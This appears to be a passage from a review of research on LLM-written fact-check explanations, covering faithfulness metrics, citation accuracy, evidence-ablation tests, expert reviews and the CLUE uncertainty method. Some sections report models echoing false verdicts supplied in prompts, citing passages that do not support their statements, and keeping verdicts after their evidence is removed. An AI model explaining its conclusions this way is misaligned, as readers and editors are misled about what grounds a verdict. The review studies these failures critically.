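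Three students at Delft University of Technology took up related questions in bachelor's theses in June 2025. One thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025), compared G-Eval with three older metrics on explanations that the small Llama 3.1 model had written for 350 PolitiFact claims. FactCC labels each sentence as consistent with the evidence or not. QAGs turns each sentence into a question and compares the answer in the evidence with the sentence. UniEval has a specially trained model answer a yes-or-no question about the explanation. If all four metrics measured faithfulness, their scores should rise and fall together, but the scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.09.

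Marinov then added up to three sentences to each explanation. When the sentences were irrelevant to the claim, two of the four metrics fell clearly, by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the sentences were on topic but unsupported, three of the metrics rose slightly and the fourth fell by 0.08. Unsupported sentences that are on topic matter more in practice, because a reader can see that a sentence about the weather doesn't belong in a fact-check but could easily believe the invented budget cut in Eastmere.

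The metrics didn't help identify wrong verdicts either. Explanations averaged 4.88 on G-Eval when the verdict was wrong and 4.75 when it was right. This is only partly a fault, because an explanation can report its evidence accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. But it means that a high score doesn't show the whole fact-check is sound.

Marinov used a small model as the G-Eval rater, and newer models are better at this. *FaithLens* compared how well models detect unsupported statements in 12 datasets. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1. On statements that require combining several passages, as PolitiHop's claims do, GPT-5.2 scored 82.9. So GPT-5.2 would probably catch many, but not all, of the errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed.

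Model raters also do better at comparing systems than at judging single texts. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports that both G-Eval and three human annotators preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations to those of two open models. In *AgentHallu* (2026), GPT-5's average ratings of explanations of where an AI agent went wrong were close to people's. Because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, averages can agree even if the rater is often wrong about individual explanations, which readers see one at a time.

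Some systems already use these scores. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two models debate the verdict itself, and the debate continues if their faithfulness scores are too low. The judge also sees the scores. If the scores are unreliable, their errors carry over into the verdict.

### Prompt styles and supplied verdicts

Serafeimidi (2025), in *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, another of the Delft theses, tested whether prompt wording makes explanations more faithful. Serafeimidi picked seven prompting styles from earlier research, dropped debate because it was too demanding to run, and added two new ones, for a total of eight. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 used each style to explain the 350 PolitiFact claims and 150 claims from HoVer, a dataset that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The explanations were rated with G-Eval.

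| Claims and model | Most accurate style | Style with the highest faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GPT-4o-mini | Relate evidence to claim first (69.4%) | Minimal (4.46) |
| PolitiFact, Llama | Act as a fact-checker (58.9%) | Minimal (4.25) |
| HoVer, GPT-4o-mini | Worked examples (65.3%) | Minimal (4.33) |
| HoVer, Llama | Worked examples (63.3%) | Step by step (4.19) |

The style that gave the most accurate verdicts never had the highest faithfulness score, although elsewhere in the thesis Serafeimidi names worked examples as best on both for Llama on HoVer. The differences in faithfulness were small, with most styles within about a tenth of a point of the best. Serafeimidi considers worked examples the best compromise. The only style that clearly changed faithfulness lowered it. This style splits the claim into questions, answers each from the evidence, and then asks for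 a verdict. On the PolitiFact claims, it scored 4.04 with GPT-4o-mini and 3.88 with Llama, and its verdicts were also the least accurate.

The prompts in the appendix suggest a reason. In the splitting style, the prompt that asks for the explanation supplies a "context", apparently the answers to the questions, and doesn't mention the evidence, so the model may have been explaining its own answers. The minimal prompt gives the claim and the evidence and asks "Thoughts?" Unlike most of the others, it doesn't tell the model to rely only on the evidence. It still got the highest scores, so that instruction either did little good or had an effect that G-Eval didn't detect.

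Serafeimidi also gave the models a verdict in the prompt, sometimes the wrong one. Supplying the correct verdict usually raised accuracy, but faithfulness scores fell in 6 of 16 combinations of model and style on the PolitiFact claims and in 12 of 16 on HoVer. When the prompt wrongly stated that a PolitiFact claim was false, GPT-4o-mini repeated the error 47 to 73 percent of the time under most styles, though some of those verdicts would have been wrong anyway. G-Eval still scored the explanations around 4.3 to 4.5, about the same as when the prompt supplied no verdict.

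With two styles, worked examples and splitting, the model mostly didn't follow the false label. Splitting probably helped because the prompt that asks for the verdict doesn't repeat the label. A developer could do the same with any style by leaving a suspected verdict out of the prompt that asks the model to decide.

The third thesis, Bordea's *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2025), found the opposite effect, with a correct label raising the faithfulness scores of four small open models. Those same models rated the explanations, and their scores partly reflected length. With the label supplied, Gemma scored highest, which Bordea attributes to its long answers that repeated much of the evidence. Given these raters, neither result is strong evidence about whether supplying a verdict makes explanations more faithful.

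Bordea also noticed that the models overlooked small additions to a claim. One HoVer claim is that the ship MV Bessel ran aground in 1972 at the second-largest island in the Mediterranean. When Bordea changed "in 1972" to "in the summer of 1972", the models still called the claim supported, although the evidence mentioned no season. An explanation of that verdict would therefore go beyond the evidence.

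### Restoring hidden citations

If an explanation cites its evidence accurately, someone who reads a cited passage should be able to tell which sentences need to cite it. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) used this as a test in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. They gave models the verdicts on 100 PolitiHop claims and a set of numbered passages for each, and told them to explain the claims and cite the passages in the text. They then removed every citation of one passage and asked an annotator which sentences should cite it.

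Suppose passage 1 is Eastmere's 2019 report and passage 2 is the one from 2025, and the model writes four sentences.

| Sentence | Cites |
|---|---|
| A. In 2019 the council listed twelve libraries. | Passage 1 |
| B. Its 2025 report lists nine. | Passage 2 |
| C. That report mentions no new ones, so three have closed. | Passage 2 |
| D. Three of twelve is a quarter, not half. | None |

The researchers hide the citations of passage 2, and the annotator chooses B, C and D. Two of these three choices are right, so precision is 2/3. The annotator found both hidden citations, so recall is 1. The score, called F1, combines the two:

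F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 = 0.8

Suppose the model had mistakenly cited passage 2 after sentence A instead of B. A careful annotator would choose B and C, but the hidden citations would be at A and C. Precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5. The score falls whether the model misplaced a citation or the annotator misjudged one, so it is reliable only with good annotators.

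The researchers recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk, and five of them judged each explanation with one randomly chosen passage hidden. They also had language models do the same task, hiding each passage in turn. In the table, results before each arrow use evidence chosen by people, and results after it use evidence chosen by the model that wrote the explanation.

| Writer | F1, human annotators | F1, GPT-4 as annotator | Explanations with all citations accurate, GPT-4 as annotator |
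|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 31% → 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.50 | 23% → 5% |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 17% → 4% |

GPT-4 cited its evidence best. Most of the other annotating models also ranked it first, so the result wasn't just due to a bias towards its own output. Yet even with evidence chosen by people, fewer than a third of its explanations had accurate citations throughout, although an F1 of 0.6 was enough to count as accurate.

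That share depends heavily on the annotator. GPT-3.5 would have passed 66 percent of the same explanations, and the small model Mistral 19 percent. Xing and colleagues rely on GPT-4 because it agreed most with people, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other language models scored 0.51 to 0.59, and two older programs that compare a passage with one sentence at a time scored 0.29 and 0.34. These agreement scores are all somewhat inflated because the researchers pooled the choices of all the human annotators and treated all wrongly chosen sentences as the same. If GPT-4 picked one wrong sentence and a person picked another, they counted as agreeing.

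Xing and colleagues conclude that evidence chosen by people is essential for better explanations. But human annotators restored GPT-4's hidden citations better when GPT-4 had chosen its own evidence. The researchers suggest that this is because people tested only one passage per explanation. However, all six models also did a version of the test with one passage per explanation, and they still restored GPT-4's citations better when people had chosen the evidence. The size of the test therefore doesn't seem to explain why people and models disagree.

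Most of the drop from 31 to 9 percent could come from the extra passages GPT-4 chose. People chose about three passages per claim and GPT-4 about five, and an explanation passes only if the citations of every passage do. If each passage had the same independent chance of passing, 31 percent for three passages would imply about 69 percent for each, and the share for five passages would be roughly 15 percent. Developers still have a reason to supply less evidence, if they can tell which passages matter. GPT-4 found three quarters of the passages that people had chosen, but 60 percent of its own choices were ones they had left out.

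### What accurate citations leave unchecked

An annotator can match a sentence to the passage it cites even if the passage doesn't support everything in the sentence. If sentence B read "After a budget cut, its 2025 report lists nine", an annotator would still match it to the 2025 report, because no other sentence in the explanation fits that report better. The explanation would get the same score, with a citation attached to an invented budget cut.

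Vague sentences can also score well. "Official records do not bear this out" fits either council report. If the model cites both reports after that sentence, an annotator who chooses the sentence each time will always be right, and the explanation gets a perfect score without mentioning any library. The score falls only if the model cites one report and the annotator can't tell which.

Hiding the citations to one passage at a time also makes the test easier. In the researchers' illustration, citations to the other passages stay visible, so an annotator can look for sentences that seem to be missing one. Explanations might score lower if all the citations were hidden at once.

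The method also doesn't test whether the cited facts add up to the verdict. An explanation could cite both council reports perfectly and still wrongly conclude that Eastmere had closed half its libraries. *RW-Post* (2026) addresses this by having people rate separately whether the explanation misuses evidence, whether its reasoning is valid, and whether it justifies the verdict. The dataset's own explanations scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1, which suggests that good explanations can meet all three demands. However, the test covered only 40 cases because people had to do the rating.

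Automatic citation checks can miss citations to irrelevant sources. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, describe a system that writes short fact-checking articles and then audits their citations. It sends a draft back for revision only if the draft has fewer than three citations, uses fewer than two sources, or leaves a substantial factual sentence uncited. The audit then removes links to sources outside the evidence, adds citations to sentences that lack them, and removes extra citations from sentences with several. As described, a sentence with a single citation to a source in the evidence passes every step, even if the source has nothing to do with the sentence. The system also prompts the model to report any conflict between the evidence and the supplied verdict instead of defending the verdict, a sensible safeguard that the debate method lacks.

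Unsupported citations are common outside fact-checking too. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which seven models' own sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of their responses. Even with web search, GPT-4o's sources did not support about 30 percent of its individual statements. The paper also cites van Dort and Heuss, who examined a model's internals and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

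A cited passage can even fully support the explanation when it had little influence on the verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* by deleting the sentences a model had cited and asking it again. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough information". One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence containing this information, a small Llama model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence that didn't support that verdict.

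On FEVER claims, GPT-4o-mini kept 45 percent of its original accuracy after the first deletion. A model that depended on its evidence would have kept none. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because the document may contain a second sentence that settles the claim. But GPT-4o-mini still kept 22 percent after four rounds of deletion, by which point little useful evidence can have been left, so it was presumably relying on what it had memorised. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much better, keeping only 2 percent after four rounds.

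Ordinary training for accuracy made the problem worse. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on FEVER claims with their evidence, which raised its accuracy from 83 to 96 percent, but the trained model kept 89 percent of that accuracy after the first deletion. Its training data had included no examples in which the right answer was to withhold judgment. When the researchers added examples with the evidence removed, the model kept only 1 percent of its accuracy after the first deletion, and its accuracy on FEVER stayed at about 96 percent. On claims about climate change, which were not in its training data, this version got 75 percent right, against 84 percent for the version trained only on complete evidence.

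## Vague and incomplete explanations: what expert reviewers found

An explanation can be faithful to its evidence and still be useless because it contains too little information. Automatic faithfulness scores don't measure this, so some researchers have asked subject experts to mark what is good and bad in explanations.

*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on fact-checking claims about mutations in cancer. The claims come from CIViC, an open database where anyone can record what a scientific article reports about a mutation, such as that tumours with the mutation respond to a certain drug. A small team of expert editors has to check the entries against the articles, and this checking has become the bottleneck.

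The experts reviewed explanations from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion and extra training on claims of this kind. Each model received a claim with passages from the article and had to decide whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. Each was prompted to give its verdict first because some models otherwise reached the limit of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, before giving one.

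| Rating | What the experts looked for |
|---|---|
| Helpful | Specific, relevant text on why the evidence supports or refutes the claim, beyond restating the claim |
| Major issue | A contradiction of the claim or evidence, a self-contradiction, or an illogical inference |
| Minor issue | Unsupported additions, poor wording, missing details, or misleading or overstated conclusions |
| Unhelpful | Text that nobody marked, presumably because it was irrelevant, repetitive or unspecific |

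The experts marked what was useful and what was wrong. This scheme has no separate mark for vagueness, so the unmarked text included vague text.

Reviewers rated 84 percent of GPT-4.1's explanations as helpful with at most minor issues, found major issues in 14 percent, and judged the remaining 2 percent or so merely unhelpful. For GPT-4.1, confident mistakes were a bigger problem than explanations with little content. Incomplete explanations may have been more common, since one that left out important details could still count as helpful. Only 39 to 45 percent of the Llama models' explanations were rated helpful.

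One of GPT-4.1's mistakes was to write that the article had tested ibuprofen. The claim mentioned the drug, but the study did not test it. Gemini, on the other hand, noticed a misprint in an article that gave a mutation as S80I in one place and S80N elsewhere. It worked out from the genetic code that S80N, the version in the claim, was correct. An editor could easily have missed the misprint.

After extra training, the small Llama model got 89 percent of verdicts right, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4.1, but its explanations were far worse. Its training data contained few explanations written by people. GPT-4.1 probably also wrote helpful explanations for some wrong verdicts. Only 16 percent of its reviewed explanations had a major issue or were unhelpful. If its verdicts were wrong as often in the reviewed sample as in the whole test (26 percent), at least one in ten reviewed explanations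 was helpful but supported a wrong verdict.

The experts agreed more about errors than about vagueness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.44 on whether a text contained an error, but only 0.15 on which text to leave unmarked. They added the marks for missing details and for misleading or overstated conclusions only in a second round, when another reviewer or the whole group went through every response again. One reviewer's opinion that an explanation is vague is therefore weak evidence.

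Reisle and colleagues also used the small Llama model to find errors in the database. They ran it three times on each of 1,431 entries and flagged an entry if any run gave an unexpected verdict. They estimate that editors could catch more than half of all errors by reviewing fewer than a fifth of the entries. This use of unstable verdicts is promising, but the estimate comes from a random sample with only seven errors, four of them in flagged entries. An expert also reviewed all the flagged entries. Of the 245 that could be checked, 91 needed action or had already been rejected or marked for revision, and the other 154 were false alarms.

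### Explanations of a supplied verdict and of the model's own

In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) had five people rate explanations that GPT-4 and several other models of the time wrote for public-health claims. The claims came from PUBHEALTH, a dataset with four labels: true, false, mixture and unproven. The models received a summary of the article on each claim, and the raters answered seven questions about each explanation.

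- Does it repeat the claim?
- Does it repeat itself?
- Which verdict does it suggest?
- Does it contradict itself?
- Does it contradict the source?
- Does it add information found in neither the claim nor the source?
- Does it leave out information that is important for explaining the verdict?

Raters agreed 94 percent of the time on whether an explanation added information, but only 71 percent of the time on whether it left something out, the lowest agreement on any question. The cancer claims showed a similar pattern. Omissions are harder to judge because the reviewer has to think of information that isn't in the text.

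GPT-4 explained 52 claims both when given the correct verdict and when it had to reach its own. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

| GPT-4's explanations | Verdict supplied | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 44% | 33% |
| Repeated themselves | 17% | 4% |
| Added outside information | 4% | 4% |
| Led raters to the correct verdict | 90% | 67% |
| Correct verdict, nothing added, nothing important missing | 77% | 60% |
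| Passed on all seven questions | 37% | 38% |

Zarharan and colleagues read more than 250 explanations from various models and concluded that the explanations were better when the model reached its own verdict than when it was given one. In their view, a model that is given the verdict tends to summarise the whole source, while one that has to reach its own looks for the information that matters. Explanations were also shorter when models reached their own verdict, averaging 94 words instead of 123.

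One claim was that the Obama administration had shut down Amber Alert, the American warning system for abducted children, because of a government shutdown. In fact the states run the system, and only a federal web page about it had closed. When given the verdict, GPT-4 wrote six sentences, mentioned the web page twice and ended by repeating the claim. When it chose the verdict itself, it wrote four sentences but left out that alerts had still gone out during the shutdown, perhaps the most convincing evidence in the source.

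The scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion. On all seven questions together, the scores of 37 and 38 percent differ by a single explanation. More explanations had a correct verdict, no additions and no omissions when GPT-4 was given the verdict, but this comparison is unfair to the version in which GPT-4 chose it, because even a clear explanation of a wrong verdict would lead raters to the wrong answer. GPT-4's own verdicts were right for 67 percent of the claims in the full test set, and the same share of explanations led raters to the correct verdict. The explanations therefore probably conveyed GPT-4's verdicts well, but about a third of those verdicts were wrong.

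Reasoning before the verdict can't explain the advantage in conciseness either, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. The prompts' wording may have mattered more. The prompt that supplied the verdict told the model to explain why the claim had that label. The one that asked for a verdict defined each label by its relation to the source, such as "contradicted by context", and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Developers who supply the verdict could try adding those definitions.

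Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4 repeat itself less, but it also raised the share of explanations containing information from outside the article, from 4 to 38 percent when GPT-4 was given the verdict. GPT-4 may have learned this from the examples, since half of the journalists' explanations in the dataset also contained outside information. Only a quarter of the journalists' explanations passed all three checks, for verdict, additions and omissions. Software had collected them from websites, and some of the collected text was not an explanation, such as a description of bushfires in Australia paired with a claim that a supplement boosts brain function.

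One of four professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) also criticised models for summarising when they should argue, saying that AI "would just give a summary of the evidence". Such a text may contain every relevant fact and still leave readers to work out why the claim is false.

### When a reader can't tell the verdict

In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) treat an explanation as uninformative if a reader cannot tell the verdict from it. They studied rumours on Twitter about events such as the 2014 hostage crisis in a Sydney café. One program classified each rumour as true, false or unverified, and another summarised the replies that had most influenced the classification.

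To test the summaries, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 each rumour and its explanation and asked which of the three verdicts the explanation supported, if any. By this test, 22 to 25 percent of the summaries were uninformative, compared with 65 to 67 percent when the explanation was only the most influential reply. However, nearly half of the summaries supported a different verdict from the one they were supposed to explain.

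Two doctoral students each judged 300 explanations and agreed 82 percent of the time on which were informative. The researchers compared the students' judgments with those of GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5.

| Judge | Agreed with people | Accepted what people called uninformative | Rejected what people called informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 69% | 43% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 64% | 42% | 33% |
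| GPT-4 | 63% | 12% | 54% |

The last two columns are calculations from the researchers' error tables. (One count for the March version, 169, is almost certainly a misprint for 269, which fits both the reported agreement and the other totals.)

Bilal and colleagues consider the agreement good enough to let a model judge the full dataset. That seems generous, since labeling every explanation informative would have matched people's judgments 58 percent of the time. The two models also make different kinds of errors. GPT-4 would be the better filter for a publisher who wants to avoid publishing empty explanations, but it would send more than half of the good ones back to an editor. GPT-3.5 would let through more than 40 percent of the empty ones. These are old models, and a newer one might do better, but its agreement rate alone would not show which kind of error it made.

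The researchers also tested whether temperature affected the judge, GPT-3.5. They gave it four explanations of one rumour, about a soldier's death in a shooting in Ottawa, three times each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. At zero, it gave each explanation the same label every time. Only four of the 72 answers differed from the usual label, all for a confusing summary that quoted a user's joke, "I don't think the soldier is dead". The judge usually labelled that summary "unverified" but sometimes "true". Both labels count as informative, so all four explanations were judged the same way on informativeness every time. The test can't show much more than that because it used only four texts about one rumour.

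The definition works well for finding the worst explanations, but it is also easy to satisfy. In the study by Zarharan and colleagues, a Llama model's entire explanation for the Amber Alert claim was that the program "was not shut down during the government shutdown". Any reader can tell from this that the verdict is "false", but the explanation gives no reason to believe it.

### Repairing an empty explanation

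Suppose someone claims that Eastmere's tap water failed every safety test last year, and a model writes:

"False. A review of the available evidence indicates that this claim is inaccurate and lacks important context."

An editor could replace it with:

"False. The water company's annual report lists 240 safety tests last year. Three found too much lead, but the other 237 passed, so the water did not fail every test."

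The new version identifies the disputed fact (how many tests the water failed), gives the counts in the annual report as evidence, and connects them to the verdict by explaining that even one passed test would disprove "every". Readers could probably make that connection themselves here, but they would need more help with a claim about a cancer mutation.

The first version is already informative by Bilal and colleagues' definition, because "inaccurate" reveals the verdict, but nothing in it is helpful by the standard that Reisle and colleagues used. Stricter wording rules wouldn't be enough to fix it, because the numbers aren't in the text. Repairing an empty explanation can therefore mean doing the fact-check again. Here, the editor has to open the report, find the tests and count the failures. If all 240 had failed, the editor would also have to change the verdict.

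### Showing journalists the steps

An editor's job is easier if a fact-checking system keeps a record of its work. In *Show Me the Work* (2025), professional fact-checkers said the explanations they need from their tools differ from the ones they write for readers. *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) presents a system that lets journalists see the result of each step.

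1. GPT-4o breaks the claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five that assume it is true and five that assume it is false, and gives a reason for each.
2. A search finds up to ten web pages for each question. It leaves out fact-checking sites and anything newer than the claim.
3. The system summarises the pages and merges the summaries into one short text per question.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, answers each question "yes", "no" or "unverified", based on that text.
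5. A separate program turns the number of each kind of answer into one of six verdicts.
6. GPT-4o-mini writes an article explaining the verdict, and the system shortens it to a summary.

One claim was that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying certain federal unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The questions included whether records showed another state starting later. Suppose the search returned a page about a different benefit, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes". The finished paragraph might then read "False. Another state began paying after Wisconsin", which is specific and gives an editor no obvious reason to doubt it. An editor who could see the steps could open the page, see that it concerns the wrong benefit and change the answer to "unverified". They could also notice that an important question was missing, which is nearly impossible to tell from the paragraph alone.

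The program in step 5 receives only the counts, so the answer to the central question affects the verdict no more than the answer to a minor one from the same group of five. An editor who reads the questions can give the central one its proper weight.

Altoe and colleagues asked 103 professional journalists, 93 percent of whom had fact-checking experience, to rate the system. The journalists saw a description of the process with an example, then rated questions, answers and summaries for five claims. Average scores ranged from 3.39 out of 5, for factual agreement between the system's summaries and those of human fact-checkers, to 3.86, for the questions. About 56 percent of the journalists found the process highly or exceptionally explainable, and another 36 percent found it adequate. Some wanted clearer rules for choosing sources and checking them for bias.

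In 60 percent of the comparisons, the journalists rated the system's summary as more credible and rigorous than the human one, and in another 21 percent they rated the two as equal. In a third of comparisons, they found that the facts in the two summaries didn't match well. If both figures cover the same comparisons, then in at least 14 percent of them a journalist saw a mismatch and still rated the system's summary at least as credible and rigorous. The human summary may sometimes have been the wrong one, but even professionals can apparently miss a factual problem in a text that seems credible.

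The study doesn't show that seeing the steps helps editors find mistakes. The journalists gave ratings but didn't correct anything, and no comparison group worked from the finished paragraph alone. Researchers could test this better by planting errors in the sources and answers, then measuring how many each group found and how long it took them.

### How much editing costs

The work of revision isn't difficult to measure. For *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024), four accounting experts each corrected the same 200 answers from a language model, and the researchers recorded how many seconds each edit took. The effort of revising fact-check explanations remains unmeasured. Gong and colleagues didn't report how much text they changed by hand, and neither Reisle and colleagues nor Zarharan and colleagues asked their reviewers to fix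 what they had criticised.

*Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest evidence. ChatGPT rewrote explanations from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact as friendly replies to invented social media posts, and two trained editors corrected both the posts and the replies. The editors restored missing statistics, removed unsupported arguments and deleted stock phrases such as "It's important to". They changed the replies more than the posts. But they always had a professional's correct version to work from, so they never had to find the evidence themselves. Repairing an explanation that a model has written from scratch should take longer.

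Reading the explanations carefully is slow. The 572 assessments in *Tell Me Why*, which involved no corrections, took around 250 hours, or about 26 minutes each.

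## Explaining why the model is uncertain: the CLUE method and its test with readers

An editor who receives an "Unknown" verdict still has to find out why the model couldn't decide. The search may have found nothing, or two sources may contradict each other, and these problems require different work. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that gets a model to identify which pieces of evidence agree or conflict and describe how they affect its certainty.

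Suppose a search about Eastmere's libraries returns both a council report saying that nine of the twelve are still open and the newspaper story that wrongly counts three branches under repair as closed. An explanation in CLUE's style might read: "False, with low certainty. The council report contradicts the claim, but the newspaper supports it by counting six closures. This conflict lowers certainty." From this, the editor would know to check which branches the newspaper had counted, which would not be clear from a figure such as "62 percent certain" alone.

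### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

CLUE first measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the permitted verdicts. This measure is called entropy:

u = −sum_i p_i ln(p_i)

where p_i is the probability of verdict i. If the only labels are "true" and "false" and the model gives them 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33.

| True | False | Entropy |
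|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.06 |

CLUE uses three labels, "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" (the evidence doesn't settle the claim), which raises the maximum entropy to about 1.10. If a model gives "neutral" a probability of 95 percent, the entropy is only about 0.23. A model can therefore be highly certain of a neutral verdict, or call a claim false with little certainty. Low entropy, like consistency between runs, doesn't mean that the verdict is right.

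Entropy can be computed from a single run, without repeating the run to see how often the results agree. But CLUE needs the model's internal activity as well as its probabilities, so it works only with open models.

### Finding the spans and steering towards them

CLUE next finds short stretches of text, or spans, that the model linked while judging the claim. A language model has many attention heads, components that each determine how much the processing of one word draws on every other word. CLUE picks the head in the model's last layer that matters most to the verdict. It then looks for groups of words that this head links strongly between the claim and each passage, and between the two passages. Neighbouring words in a group form a span. For Eastmere, one pair of linked spans might be "closed half" in the claim and "nine libraries" in the council report.

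GPT-4o then labels each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated", and the three pairs with the strongest links go into the prompt. The model gives its verdict and then explains how these pairs affect its certainty.

A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while it writes. Sun and colleagues switched off each attention head in turn on 300 claims and selected the 100 that changed the entropy most. In these heads, CLUE multiplies the attention on everything outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales the total to 100 percent. Spans that had 20 percent of a head's attention end up with about 96 percent. The whole procedure adds about two seconds to the 15 that a plain prompt takes.

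The weak point is the labelling. CLUE is meant to explain the uncertainty of one model, but GPT-4o decides which spans conflict. If the first model had read two passages as agreeing and GPT-4o labelled them "disagree", the explanation would describe a conflict that played no part in the verdict. (Having Qwen2.5-14B label its own pairs is possible, but it lowered the faithfulness scores slightly.)

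The researchers checked 150 pairs by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86 percent correctly. In 35 pairs, at least one span was incomplete or nearly meaningless, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". The finished explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 wrongly labelled pairs.

### Inserting a word to test faithfulness

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Researchers can instead change the input and check whether the verdict and the explanation change together. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" to the question might change the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit. A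 faithful explanation would mention the secrecy if it changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't.

CLUE's test works the same way, but it measures the change in entropy instead of checking whether the verdict flips. The researchers used 600 claims from each of two datasets, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (claims from fact-checking sites). They made 12 altered versions of each claim and its evidence by inserting a random adjective or adverb. For every version, they recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation contained the new word. The score is the correlation between the two, which would be 1 if explanations perfectly tracked which words mattered and 0 if there was no relation.

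The plain prompt used for comparison told the model to find the three most influential pairs of spans by itself.

| Model and claims | Plain prompt | CLUE, spans only | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
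| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE scored higher than the plain prompt every time, and steering always helped. The plain prompt's negative scores mean that its explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. But CLUE's scores are still very low. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation.

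Sun and colleagues make the gains sound larger by treating each 0.01 of correlation as one percentage point in how often explanations mention influential words. That conversion holds only if the explanations mention about half of all inserted words. If they mentioned 5 percent, a correlation of 0.10 would mean a difference of about 4 points instead of 10. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 7,200 altered inputs as independent although each claim produced 12 of them. Even with these tests, only one of the three HealthVer results with steering reached the researchers' stricter threshold.

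The choice of model affected scores more than CLUE did. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering scored 0.12 on HealthVer with the plain prompt, compared with 0.033 for Qwen2.5 with steering. CLUE raised the reasoning model's score to 0.18.

The test also misses some serious faults. An explanation that quotes the whole claim counts as mentioning the inserted word, even if the word plays no role in the explanation. And because the test uses only the size of the entropy change, an explanation could still score well if it stated that a conflict raised the model's certainty when the conflict lowered it.

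### Twelve raters and three explanations

The researchers also had 12 people from Prolific rank explanations of 40 claims. For each claim, the raters saw one explanation from the plain prompt and one from each version of CLUE, all written by Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers report that CLUE's explanations came first 68 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the question, compared with 25 to 33 percent for the plain prompt.

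Two of the three explanations that raters compared came from CLUE, so one of them would have ranked first about 67 percent of the time if the raters had chosen at random. For overall quality, one of them ranked first 68 percent of the time. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73 percent, and on avoiding redundancy, at 76 percent. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.97 for the plain prompt, 1.91 for CLUE with spans only and 1.93 for CLUE with steering, where 1 is best.

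The raters also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, 18 of the 20 reported scores were below 0.16, and most of those were below 0.03. So the ratings are weak evidence for preferring CLUE.

Better ratings would not have shown that the explanations were faithful to the model, either. *ICE* (2026) measured how closely highlighted words from three models matched the words that people considered important, and found no correlation between this match and faithfulness.

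### Training models to name what influenced them

CLUE leaves the model unchanged. Other researchers have tried to train models to give more faithful explanations, but nobody can write the correct explanations for them to learn from. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead constructs "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are merely more likely to pass a test than the model's own.

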